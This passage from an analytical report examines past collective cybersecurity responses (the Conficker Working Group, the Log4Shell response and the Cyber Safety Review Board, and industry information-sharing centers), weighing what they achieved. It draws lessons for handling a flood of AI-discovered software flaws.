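Each day, every machine infected with C independently picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random, so a single open name would reach about 1% of the machines. If the author registered *k* open names, the probability that a given machine would miss all of them was about 0.99 to the power *k*. The author would have needed about 69 open names to reach half the machines in one day, or one open name a day for 69 days.

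This made a single slip much less harmful but a registry's refusal more harmful. If the formula spread the names evenly, each country had about 450 a day. If one registry had declined to block its share, the worm's author could have reached about 99% of C's machines in a day by registering all of those names. So the group could tolerate clerical mistakes against C but not many missing registries, and it could not compel anyone to take part.

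Machines infected with C could also update one another, so an author who reached a few of them might not have needed to reach the rest. Some members suspected that the 50,000 names were a diversion meant to exhaust them. That was a large part of why many kept A and B as the priority even while C was getting the attention. A and B were also much more widespread, with between 5 and 13 million computers infected a year after the outbreak. Machines infected with C appeared at more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 and at 300,000 to 400,000 by December.

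### April 1 and after

The press treated April 1 as the day of the attack, and *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment on the worm. The working group expected little to happen, and nothing did. It had been giving reporters a list of questions and answers explaining that April 1 was only the first day on which C would check for instructions, and members worried that an uneventful day would make people stop caring. The Rendon Group writes that all of C's domains had been blocked, which is hard to reconcile with its own report that a few registries declined.

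A week later the author updated the machines infected with version C anyway, through their direct connections to one another. The update, version E, installed a program that sent spam and another that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. Version E removed itself on May 3, leaving C in place. The Rendon Group found no sign of later updates or orders.

By May the mailing lists had gone quiet, and nobody could say when the work would end. The group had discussed this on a conference call in February without settling it, and the country registries now wanted to know how long they would have to keep blocking names for one worm. Nearly all agreed to continue until the end of 2009. Some later withdrew because blocking names and checking owners took staff time, even without fees.

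### What members said worked

The Rendon Group's evidence comes from insiders. Interviewees reviewed and corrected the draft, and core members helped write the recommendations. Joffe, who became the working group's chair, stresses on an archive page, Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, that the research was independent, but he also thanks two members there for getting it funded. Both were among the 15 interviewees. None of the 15 worked for an internet provider, the kind of company that would have had to contact the owners of infected machines. Because the interviewees had reasons to think well of the effort, their criticisms are probably more reliable than their praise.

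Members of the group gave much of the credit to existing relationships. One said, "we all knew each other," and another estimated that 80% to 90% of the names would also appear on any list of people who had fought earlier malicious software. That matches what Forrest and Quarantelli found among fire victims and citizen groups.

Members also credited the group's practice of deciding by consensus, without a hierarchy. Campana led at first, because Microsoft was responsible for the patch, and Joffe led later, but neither could give orders. Companies had joined with reservations about helping their competitors, and consensus meant that no rival could overrule them. The group also avoided votes that might have split it.

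Sinkhole data was a more concrete source of rivalry because it identified infected companies, which were potential customers for security firms. Some firms register the domains that infected machines contact in order to sell cleanup services to the victims. In early February the group moved the data from several members' servers to Georgia Tech, a university that sold no security products, and companies signed agreements on who could use which data. Members considered this one of their better decisions, although several researchers thought too few people ever analyzed the data.

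They gave the most credit to ICANN and the registries. Without their help, the group would have known each day's domains but been unable to block most of them. Piscitello describes a division of labor that few organizations could have managed alone, in which researchers analyzed the worm, others traced the infections, ICANN made introductions, and the registries blocked the domains.

### What members said failed

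No one in the group could assign a task and expect it to get done. One member called the group a "coalition of the willing" and said anyone who felt pushed would quit. Another said "only tasks that are short and pointed get done." Several members suggested a paid staff, but none wanted more than five people on it.

When the Rendon Group asked members of the working group what they would tell themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a long effort. Nobody started one project on the worm's encryption because it would have taken at least six months, and they did not expect the working group to last that long. Many worked nights and weekends until they burned out. The working group had also never agreed on what would count as finished. In February, some thought they only needed to hold the botnet off until Microsoft and the antivirus companies could get their tools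 to everyone.

Members of the group disagreed about whether the same people could have handled two Conficker-sized threats at once. One thought they would have found a way, and another said "No chance". A third thought they had already faced two at once, and that a criminal botnet called Zeus had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker. The third answer is probably the most worrying in the study for responses to AI models that find thousands of flaws.

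US officials on the mailing lists took information but gave little back, except through personal contacts. US-CERT, the government's emergency response team, joined the list only in mid-March. Some members learned that officials had copied their research word for word into classified briefings without naming the source. This was insulting, and it could also mislead analysts, who might see the same finding in two places and take it as confirmed when it had only one origin. Members disagreed about what they wanted from the government instead. Several thought US government leadership would have made it harder to get other countries' registries to cooperate.

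Members also quarreled over credit. On February 6 a news site reported that OpenDNS and Kaspersky planned to register the worm's domains, and others on the mailing lists accused people of trying to take credit for everyone's work. The group agreed to keep quiet until the joint announcement, but some members talked to reporters anyway.

### Inclusion against speed and trust

The day before the announcement, members were already discussing how large the group should be, and they never settled the question. The group needed more than 100 registries to block Conficker C's domains and internet providers everywhere to clean up infected machines. The founders didn't know most of these people, and each newcomer slowed decisions and made leaks more likely.

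Recruiting through friends also left people out. A researcher who joined more than a month late said "nobody invited us". When he asked colleagues why they had stayed away, one said he hadn't been invited either and had never thought of joining as an option. SRI had nobody in the group when it published its analysis of Conficker A and B on February 4, although the analysis circulated widely among the members.

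By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. Baccas (2011), in *Book Worm*, recalls a panelist at a security conference saying that criminals were on the lists. This paraphrase of a passing remark is weak evidence, but the members had to act as though the claim might be true.

The group responded in mid-March by splitting into subgroups. About a dozen people, largely self-selected, made the main decisions on their own mailing list. Other subgroups handled the analysis of the worm, the domains, the sinkhole data and public relations, and a cleanup subgroup formed after April 1. Each subgroup could again vet its own members. Nearly everyone interviewed approved of the split and wished it had happened sooner. But the split also meant that subgroups did not always tell each other what they were doing, and even some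 leaders lost track of the overall effort.

Secrecy also limited what outsiders could learn. Leder and Werner had found exploitable weaknesses in Conficker, but they left that section out of their published paper at the group's request. Members debated such requests at length because they had no rules for them. But cleanup depended on sharing information with strangers, since, as one member said, "You can't control who gets infected."

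### Cleanup

Members called remediation an "absolute failure" and a "complete failure". The sinkhole gave them the addresses of infected machines, but they could not send those machines a program to remove the worm, because the worm accepted only programs its author had signed. Laws in some countries also prohibited sending one. Joffe complained in a Canadian newspaper that a law against running programs on other people's computers without permission stopped the defenders from releasing a cure. The group therefore had to rely on persuasion, contacting internet providers through whoever knew someone there. The providers would then have had to contact their customers, many of whom ran pirated copies of Windows and seldom installed patches.

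Independent researchers Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten later measured the result in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), using the sinkhole's logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. A raw count of internet addresses would have been misleading because, for example, German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week. The researchers therefore counted addresses per hour. They also corrected for the number of broadband subscribers and fitted a curve to each country, with a period of growth followed by a steady percentage decline.

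In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group began blocking domains. Blocking had cut the worm off from its author, but the worm could spread without orders. After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that owners of infected computers were less likely than others to replace them.

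Several countries had set up national centers that helped internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centers on the growth, peak or decline of infections. Software piracy and the general level of technological development explained 78% of the differences in peak infection between countries, even after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Only a handful of countries had centers, so the study could have missed a small effect, and staff in Germany said that much of the country's work on Conficker came before its center opened. The researchers praise Finland for infection rates that stayed low for years. Its national response team, telecom regulator and main providers had been notifying users since 2005.

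The researchers also suggest that providers may have ignored Conficker because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, the group's success at containing it weakened everyone else's reason to clean up. Ignoring it would have been a mistake, because in late 2014 about 15% of the addresses that the researchers saw infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also had Conficker. Comparing the lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, gave 6%, still far more than chance would produce.

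### Did the group prevent an attack?

All but one of the interviewees called the group at least a qualified success in slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a serious attack. Any broad version of this claim is contradicted by the events of April 2009, when the worm's author reached machines infected with Conficker C and apparently rented them out. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus software, for $50 to $100 each. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people associated with the $72 million scheme.

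The claim is stronger for A and B. After March the group is not known to have let another domain through, and millions of machines stayed out of the author's reach. Whether this averted an attack depends on whether the author wanted one. Theories at the time ranged from a criminal spam business to a state's weapon. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarizes a later explanation by Mark Bowden, a journalist who wrote a book about the worm. Bowden wrote that most experts now believe Ukrainian criminals built it for theft and were more successful than they wanted to be. The alarm it caused made the botnet "too hot to use". Bowden relied on a 2015 article in a journal with restricted circulation, and some experts still disagree.

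If Bowden is right, publicity may have protected people as much as the blocking did. The group contributed to the publicity, but a worm on millions of computers, including some in the British, French and German armed forces, would have been news without the group's help.

C's later history supports this reading. Its machines could still take orders from one another after April 2009, whatever happened to the domains, but the author sent them nothing more that anyone noticed. Blocked domains can't explain that silence, so the author probably lost interest or feared arrest, and the same motives would have applied to A and B. But the author exploited the missed domains in March during the short time they were open, so the blocking was evidently holding back somebody who was still trying. The group can reasonably claim that it denied the author several million machines during the weeks when the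 author most wanted them. Its members thought a truly determined author would eventually have found another gap. Piscitello wrote in June 2009 that the response had forced botnet operators "out of comfort zone but not out of business".

### What lasted

The working group decided not to take on other threats. Members argued that the next one would need different people, and no one who spoke to the Rendon Group wanted a standing organization to handle every threat. They preferred small groups that form as needed and share tools such as mailing lists and vetting procedures. The Rendon Group reports that several later groups, with many of the same members, modeled themselves on this one and split into subgroups from the start. It doesn't name them, so readers can't check how closely they followed the model or whether they did better.

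ICANN's changes are easier to verify. It created the Expedited Registry Security Request, a procedure that lets a registry facing an attack ask to be excused from parts of its contract. It also proposed a permanent response center for the domain name system. Piscitello thought that volunteers might not always be available at short notice, but he warned against replacing them with formal bodies, since some people could not join those for legal or political reasons. He also quoted an unnamed expert who expected less tolerance the next time a group broke the rules.

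The blocking continued. In September 2011 Bowden told the San Francisco radio station KALW (2011) that members were still compiling lists of infected computers, including some on networks inside the FBI and the Pentagon. The logs that Asghari and colleagues studied run to September 2014, more than five years after the worm's last known update.

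## The Log4Shell response, from December 2021

In December 2021 thousands of security staff, software vendors, volunteers and officials worked on the Log4Shell flaw at the same time, and nobody could direct them all. The response had no name, no membership and no core group like the roughly a dozen people who made the Conficker Working Group's main decisions.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up the Board, a panel of 15 officials and industry experts, to investigate major cyber incidents. It heard from nearly 80 organizations and individuals in 90 days. Participation was voluntary, and nine organizations declined or did not reply, including VMware, whose servers attackers had targeted through the flaw. The Board's praise for CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, also deserves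 some caution, because CISA's director commissioned the review and a CISA official sat on the Board.

### A component nobody had listed

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to keep a log, a running record of events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. In July 2013 they accepted a feature from an outside contributor that let Log4j look up information on other computers. Unfortunately, Log4j also carried out lookup instructions that appeared inside the messages it was recording. Much of what a server records is text that strangers supply, such as the name of a visitor's browser. An attack took three steps:

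1. The attacker sent a server some text containing an instruction to look something up at an address the attacker controlled.
2. The server recorded the text, and Log4j carried out the instruction.
3. The attacker's computer replied by pointing to a program, which the server downloaded and ran.

The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the target had to click on anything. US government analysts rated the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw to Log4j's design rather than a coding mistake, since the component handled text from strangers the same way as any other text. Security researchers had shown at a conference in 2016 that attackers could run programs through this kind of lookup. The Board concluded that a reviewer with the right experience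 could have caught the problem in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review.

Apache doesn't track who uses its software, so it couldn't notify them directly. Developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. Companies built those projects into products, and other companies built on the products. Many organizations therefore ran Log4j without knowing it, and the Board estimated that it was on hundreds of millions of devices. A software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, is supposed to solve this problem. But when the Board asked groups representing organizations that used these lists, none reported having found Log4j with them. The lists often lacked version numbers, and their formats varied too much for software to read them.

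Affected machines were easier to find with Conficker, because they contacted the defenders' sinkhole, exposing their addresses. With Log4Shell, each organization had to search its own systems.

Defenders faced the same search again in November 2026 with Java4Shell, a critical flaw in Java itself. Otto (2026) reports in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that researchers at the firm Calif found it with the help of AI, and that a short string of letters can trigger it. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026), written for Java programmers checking whether they are exposed, traces the flaw from packaged software to the machine running it and points out where scanners stop.

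### From a private email to four patches

On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer on the security team of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. Apache wanted to fix it quickly and judged an embargo impractical, because so many parties used Log4j. On November 29, its developers began working on the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. They added it to the public code on December 5 and posted a test version the next day. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) counts this as the patch's release and calls it rapid, but most users had no reason to install a test version that came without a security advisory.

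For ten days, anyone who read Log4j's public code could see what the developers were fixing. On December 9 the Alibaba engineer wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted an analysis of Apache's test version with a partly blacked-out screenshot of an exploit. The Board therefore thought it reasonable to suppose that someone at or near BoundaryX had found the flaw in that version. BoundaryX did not answer the Board's questions, and the Board could not confirm the theory.

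Apache released version 2.15.0 on December 10, sooner than it had planned. One company saw a jump in scanning for the flaw less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. The Board searched classified and unclassified government data and companies' records for attacks before the disclosure, and found only some activity in the first days of December that looked like tests of the engineer's own demonstration.

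The Board advised open-source projects to treat any public code change that fixes a flaw as an announcement of the flaw, and to publish the advisory at the same time. In 2026, Google's Project Zero applied similar reasoning to finished patches.

Publicity then drew more researchers to Log4j, and they found more flaws. The fix in version 2.15.0 was insufficient in some configurations. Apache published further vulnerabilities on December 14, 18 and 28, which it fixed in versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1. A firm that followed every release upgraded four times in under three weeks, over the holidays. The Board mentions "patching fatigue", and *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) provides some evidence of it, since open-source projects were slower to adopt the later fixes. But those flaws were also less severe, so the projects may have been setting sensible priorities.

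### Coordination without a center

Many of the people the Board interviewed first heard of the flaw on social media, especially Twitter, where researchers posted new variants of the attack, the tricks attackers used to disguise it, and ways to detect it. Within two days of the disclosure, companies including Splunk, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Google had published guidance on their own websites. A security firm can win customers by publishing useful advice early, so rivalry probably led to more advice. Conficker's defenders, by contrast, had quarreled over data that identified potential customers.

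Defenders most needed to cooperate on finding out which products contained Log4j. On December 13, CISA opened a public list of these products, with what to do about each, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, and staff of the Dutch national cybersecurity center helped set it up, and many other researchers added products. Customers had trouble checking for Log4j inside products they had bought, but they could all use a single entry from the vendor or from a researcher who had checked. Contributors didn't need to know or trust one another, because others could test their entries.

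CISA also ran a smaller, closed effort through its new Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brought together government agencies and large technology and security companies. Members sent CISA 17 threat analyses days before the companies published them, and some material they never published. They talked on Slack, with one channel for companies and another for government agencies. One member told the Board that information went both ways, especially early on. A single member's account is weak evidence, but it is more favorable than what the Conficker volunteers said about their dealings with US officials.

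CISA chose which outside guidance to share mainly by the reputation and earlier work of whoever wrote it. Because time was short, it also shared material it had not checked and told readers to verify it themselves.

Some organizations were under government pressure to respond. CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies but not to private companies. It set the agencies a deadline of December 24, which *Unraveling Log4Shell* describes, and added an emergency directive on December 17. On January 4 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned in a post that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against the flaw. The Commission had not coordinated the post directly with CISA. According to anecdotal reports that reached the Board, the post led many companies to act. If those reports are right, goodwill explains less of the response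 than the participants' accounts suggest.

Patching was also hard to divide up, because a company could fix programs it had written but had to wait for the vendor to fix products it had bought, and that vendor might be waiting for another. In the meantime, staff blocked outgoing traffic from affected servers, deleted the file containing the faulty code, filtered incoming requests or disconnected machines. Many of these measures helped for a few days, until newer guidance replaced them.

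### Communications overload

People told the Board that they had felt a sense of common struggle, but that the flood of well-meant information soon became overwhelming. The Board devoted an appendix to this "communications overload", with a sample of 30 notices, articles and advisories, nine of them from December 10. That day, defenders could read Apache's announcement, alerts from CISA, the National Security Agency and the German government, posts from several security companies, and coverage in *The Guardian*. Defenders had to read this material to find out that much of it was repeated.

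Advice also went out of date quickly. A team that decided on Monday to install 2.15.0 could learn on Tuesday that it needed 2.16.0. Some teams used severity scores to decide what to fix first, but the scores don't reflect whether a particular company's server is reachable from the internet or does anything important. Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks*, about another suspected flaw in 2026, also emphasizes the difference between what is technically possible and what is a real risk.

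Researchers and security firms also set off alarms when they scanned the internet to see how many servers were vulnerable, because such a scan looks much like an attack to a server's owner. The internet company Akamai assessed that about 57% of the exploitation activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious actors. Another company attributed a high volume of the early attempts to security vendors and researchers. This influx of helpers was the kind of convergence that follows a disaster. GreyNoise, a firm that tracks scanning, offered a free service that identified known harmless scanners.

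Interviewees wanted one authoritative source whose advice their teams could carry out, and the Board recommended that CISA become better at providing it. Relying on such a source can be slower, because unchecked posts on social media sometimes appeared before any credible institution had issued guidance. The Log4Shell responders could not split into vetted subgroups as the Conficker group had, so each organization had to judge for itself which information to trust.

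### What it cost, and whether it worked

One federal department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 staff hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw, or about 16 people working full time for a year. Across organizations, the work lasted weeks or months and delayed other jobs, including the repair of other vulnerabilities. An executive at a security company recalled that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend". Four years before AI models began to find flaws by the thousand, the Board warned that burnout could drive people out of the profession, and that the profession could not keep spending most of its resources reacting to a steady stream of new flaws.

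The Board was somewhat surprised that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, and by July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. Security companies did report ransomware cases, intrusions by state-backed hackers, and servers hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. Attackers exploited the flaw so often in three weeks of December that CISA listed it among the most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2021.

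The evidence doesn't show whether the response worked. No authoritative source on exploitation existed. Many organizations did not record attacks that used Log4j, and those that did mostly had no duty to report them. Any undetected break-ins also went unreported. Even if the true number was low, attackers may have had easier ways in, or the experts may have overestimated the threat. Measuring the response's effect would have required comparing break-ins at firms that patched quickly with break-ins at similar firms that patched slowly, and nobody had the data. The US intelligence agencies told the Board that their own analysis did not contradict its findings, which is weaker than confirming them.

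Researchers have better data on exploitation attempts. They use network telescopes, blocks of internet addresses that host no services, so all incoming traffic is unsolicited. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) covers two months of traffic at four vantage points on two continents. Singh and colleagues monitored 209 addresses in India from December 2021 to October 2025. Attempts continued throughout, but they increasingly came from a small set of recurring sources and used more obfuscation. Singh and colleagues also cite an earlier study that attributed a fall in attempts after early 2022 to defenders' fast response. That inference is shaky because some of the early scanners were researchers, who would have stopped once they had their measurements, and because researchers can't tell from attempts on empty addresses whether attempts on real servers succeeded.

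The closest thing to a measure of the response's success comes from Contrast Security, which sells protection for running software. According to IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, the company's data from late 2024 showed that unprotected applications faced more than two successful exploit attempts a month on average. The company has a commercial interest in this figure, and its customers are not a random sample.

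### How fast the flaw disappeared

Active open-source projects moved quickly. *Drop it All or Pick it Up?* (2024) reports a median of 4.88 days between the disclosure and a proposed fix, which developers accepted about a day later. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning* gives a similar average of 5.83 days, though some projects took 11 or 12. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) uses a stricter test, updating to version 2.17.0. About 73% of the packages that used Log4j did so within three months and 95% within a year, while the rest took longer or never updated. These studies cover public code, which is the easiest to observe and probably among the best maintained. The Board admitted that it had not reached makers of medical devices or home networking equipment.

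Sonatype, which sells tools for finding vulnerable components, also runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, so it can count how many Log4j downloads are of vulnerable versions. Its counts appear in IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*, Sonatype's own *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* and, most recently, Woollacott's (2026) *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*. ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell* includes a figure that David Nalley, Apache's president, gave a US Senate committee.

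| Period | Share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **At disclosure, December 2021** | Over 99% | Woollacott |
| **January 2022** | Nearly half | IT Pro |
| **Early 2022, Nalley's testimony** | About 30% | ASIS International |
| **2022, Sonatype's study** | 40% | SC Media |
| **2024** | 13% | SC Media |
| **2025** | About 13%, or 40 million downloads | Sonatype |
| **2026 overall** | Nearly 12% | Woollacott |
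| **Latest count, December 2026** | 10.3%, or 2.49 million downloads | Woollacott |

The share of Log4j downloads that are vulnerable versions fell by half in a month and has barely moved since 2024. SC Media describes the 13% as installations, but it counts downloads. An automated system may download the same old version every time it rebuilds a program, which inflates the count, while a server that nobody rebuilds is never counted. Contrast Security measured running programs and got a similar figure, with 12% of Java applications on vulnerable versions in late 2024.

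Safe versions have been free for five years, so a shortage of patches can't explain the remainder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) quotes Sonatype's term "corrosive risk", meaning flaws that keep spreading because users don't move to the fixed version. In 2022 the Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for a decade or longer. Halfway through that decade, the forecast looks sound. As with Conficker, people cooperated intensely while the threat was news, but the remaining cleanup depended on owners who had stopped thinking about it.

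### China's disclosure rules

An Alibaba engineer in China gave the response its 15 days of warning, and Chinese regulators may have punished the company. Because Alibaba's products included Log4j, the Board reasoned that a 2021 Chinese rule required the company to report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba had reported it on December 13, 19 days after the email to Apache and 17 days after the deadline. Later that month, Reuters, the BBC and Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat information sharing partnership because it had been slow to report the flaw.

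The Board could not verify the reason. The ministry's statement did not mention a sanction and called Alibaba's work "worthy of recognition", and the Chinese official who delivered it would not take questions. The Board feared that punishment would make researchers in China hesitate to report serious flaws privately to foreign developers.

This argument is about incentives, and the Board offered no case of a researcher who had kept quiet. The rules don't forbid a Chinese company to tell the developer as well as the ministry. Perhaps companies are more likely to keep reporting flaws abroad while making sure that the ministry hears at once. The Board also worried that the Chinese government could then exploit flaws before anyone had patched them. If Alibaba had met the deadline, the ministry would have known about Log4Shell two weeks before Apache released a fix. The rules also bar people from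 publishing vulnerabilities during "major national events" without police permission, which could lengthen that gap. The Board was a US government body whose members included the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, so it was hardly a neutral judge of China, but the two-day rule is public and its effect on timing is easy to calculate.

### What became of the Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to preserve lessons like these. In a review of its first inquiry, the Board (2023) asked for the structure, legal powers and money it needed to be "built to last". It completed two more investigations, one of the hacking group Lapsus$ and one of a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email. In April 2024 it blamed the intrusion on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

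In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation against US telephone networks. The Department of Homeland Security described the dismissals as a way to cut costs (Hanson 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). In a letter that May, Mark Warner and other senators urged the department to re-establish the Board (Office of Senator Warner 2025). It was still empty in November 2026. The White House also had no National Cyber Director then, and CISA had been without a leader since January 2025 (Rosenzweig 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*).

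The Board had weaknesses. It relied on voluntary cooperation, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a case. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that nothing prevented conflicts of interest. The Log4j panel included employees of Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto Networks was also among the nine organizations that did not answer the panel's questions.

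Two bills would create a successor. CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill, which would set up a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks. According to Hanson, the board would have the power to demand evidence. In November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Both bills are in committee and will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

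## What standing information-sharing centers achieve

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) are meant to pass a warning from the first company an attacker hits to others in its industry, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board studied attacks after they were over. Members join before an emergency, and the oldest centers date from 1999, so their record shows how much competitors tell one another in ordinary times.

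The idea for these centers came from Presidential Decision Directive 63, which Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. The Clinton Administration's white paper on the directive (1998) told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of banks, power grids, telephone networks and other vital systems to create a center, and to let the owners design it. Officials had in mind one center for the whole private sector, possibly modeled on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with technical experts and no regulatory or police powers. Industries set up their own instead. By January 2001 banking, telecommunications and electric power each had one, and 19 information technology companies had just announced a fourth, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001).

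Most ISACs are nonprofits. Members of the financial center pay dues that rise with their size, while the center for state and local governments ran for two decades on federal money and charged its members nothing. Funding has been a problem from early on. In its 2004 testimony *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed it among the centers' main challenges, along with building trust and persuading more of each industry to join.

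### How a report travels

The details vary between centers, but a report usually goes through five steps:

1. A member's security staff notice something, such as an email that tries to install malicious software.
2. They send the center the technical details, called indicators. These might be the sender's address, the server that the software contacts, or a fingerprint of the file. They can usually withhold their company's name.
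3. The center's analysts check the report, remove whatever would identify the member or its customers, and add what they know from other reports.
4. The analysts mark the result with a color that limits who may see it, then send it out by email, through a members' website or as an automated feed.
5. Other members search their own records for the same indicators, block them, and ideally report back what they found.

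The colors come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use worldwide. Recipients may not pass on red information. They may share amber information with colleagues, and with customers who need it to protect themselves. They may share green information with the wider security community and clear information with anyone. The colors have no legal force of their own, so a center's main sanction against a member who ignores them is to stop sending that member information.

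Anonymity makes reporting safer, but it hides which members never report. A report that omits the victim's line of business or how the attacker got in may lack what the reader most needs to know.

### What auditors found

The best numbers come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), an exchange that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in 2016 and that its cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs. Companies, agencies, ISACs and foreign governments can join for free. A participant's computers send indicators in a standard format, CISA's analysts delete personal information unrelated to the threat, and the system passes the rest on to the other participants. Other federal agencies learn who sent an indicator only if the sender agrees.

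The department's inspector general has audited the program every two years. The table combines figures from two of its reports, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) and *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| **2016** | 104 | 0.2 |
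| **2017** | 188 | 1.7 |
| **2018** | 252 | 4.4 |
| **2019** | 268 | 4.6 |
| **2020** | 304 | 12.0 |
| **2021** | 150 | 9.9 |
| **2022** | 135 | 0.8 |
| **2023** | 88 | 1.1 |
| **2024** | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators shared depends little on the number of participants. Between 2020 and 2021, half the participants left, but the number of indicators fell by less than a fifth. It fell sharply in 2022, when one federal agency stopped sending its roughly 9 million indicators. The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The number recovered in 2024 because of a single cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the year's total would have been at most 2.3 million.

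Even these totals are too high, because the government counts some indicators twice. The 2018 total of 4.4 million adds the about 408,000 indicators that private participants could see to the 4 million in the federal feed, which already included those 408,000.

Only two of the 188 participants connected to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2017 sent indicators, and nine of the 252 connected in 2018 did. The inspector general considered the lack of contributions the main obstacle to better information. Of 17 participants the auditors asked about quality, 11 complained that the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and 5 called the program effective or helpful. For the 2025 audit, 10 of the 135 participants contacted responded, all of them private. Those 10 found AIS useful, but the participants who respond are probably the ones who use the program.

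AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $1.20 per indicator in 2024 and $15 at 2022 volumes. Neither figure shows whether the money was well spent, because the audits don't measure how many attacks the indicators stopped. In 2023 GAO recommended that the White House's cyber office choose measures of results for information sharing. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation. The inspectors general of seven departments and agencies concluded in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024, but they were mainly checking whether agencies had followed the law. They also reported that CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it had decided that their presumed successes didn't justify the cost of equipment and staff.

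### The attacks on US banks

AIS is a weak case, in which many participants who don't know each other connect to one automated system. The usual example of a strong case is the financial center's work during the attacks of 2012 and 2013.

In September 2012 a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic, so that customers couldn't log in. The attacks came almost weekly, usually between Tuesday and Thursday during business hours. In 2016 US prosecutors indicted seven Iranians, whom they accused of working for companies that served Iran's government. According to the indictment, the campaign hit 46 companies, most of them financial, on at least 176 days. The financial sector's information-sharing center raised its threat level to "high" within days of the first wave. By the industry's own account, banks that had already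 been attacked shared what the traffic looked like and what had blocked it, so the next targets could prepare.

This was close to an ideal situation for sharing. The attackers used similar methods on one bank after another, so the first victim's notes were very useful to the next. The banks also risked little by sharing them, because everyone could see when a bank's website was down, and a description of the junk traffic exposed neither the bank's customers nor the weak points of its internal network. And the banks had staff who could act on the notes the same day.

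Sharing did not end the attacks, which went on for about eight months. No one has compared banks that used the center with similar banks that didn't, so the case for it relies on what participants say, as the case for the Conficker Working Group largely does.

Many members of other centers couldn't do what the banks did. A small water utility may have nobody assigned to check its records, and it can't report an attack it doesn't notice. According to OODA Loop, an early GAO review of five industries' centers (telecommunications, electricity, information technology, energy and water) found that they weren't sharing much with the government either.

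### Why members take more than they give

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analyzed how sharing affects a firm's incentives. A simplified version of their model, with two identical firms, illustrates the reasoning.

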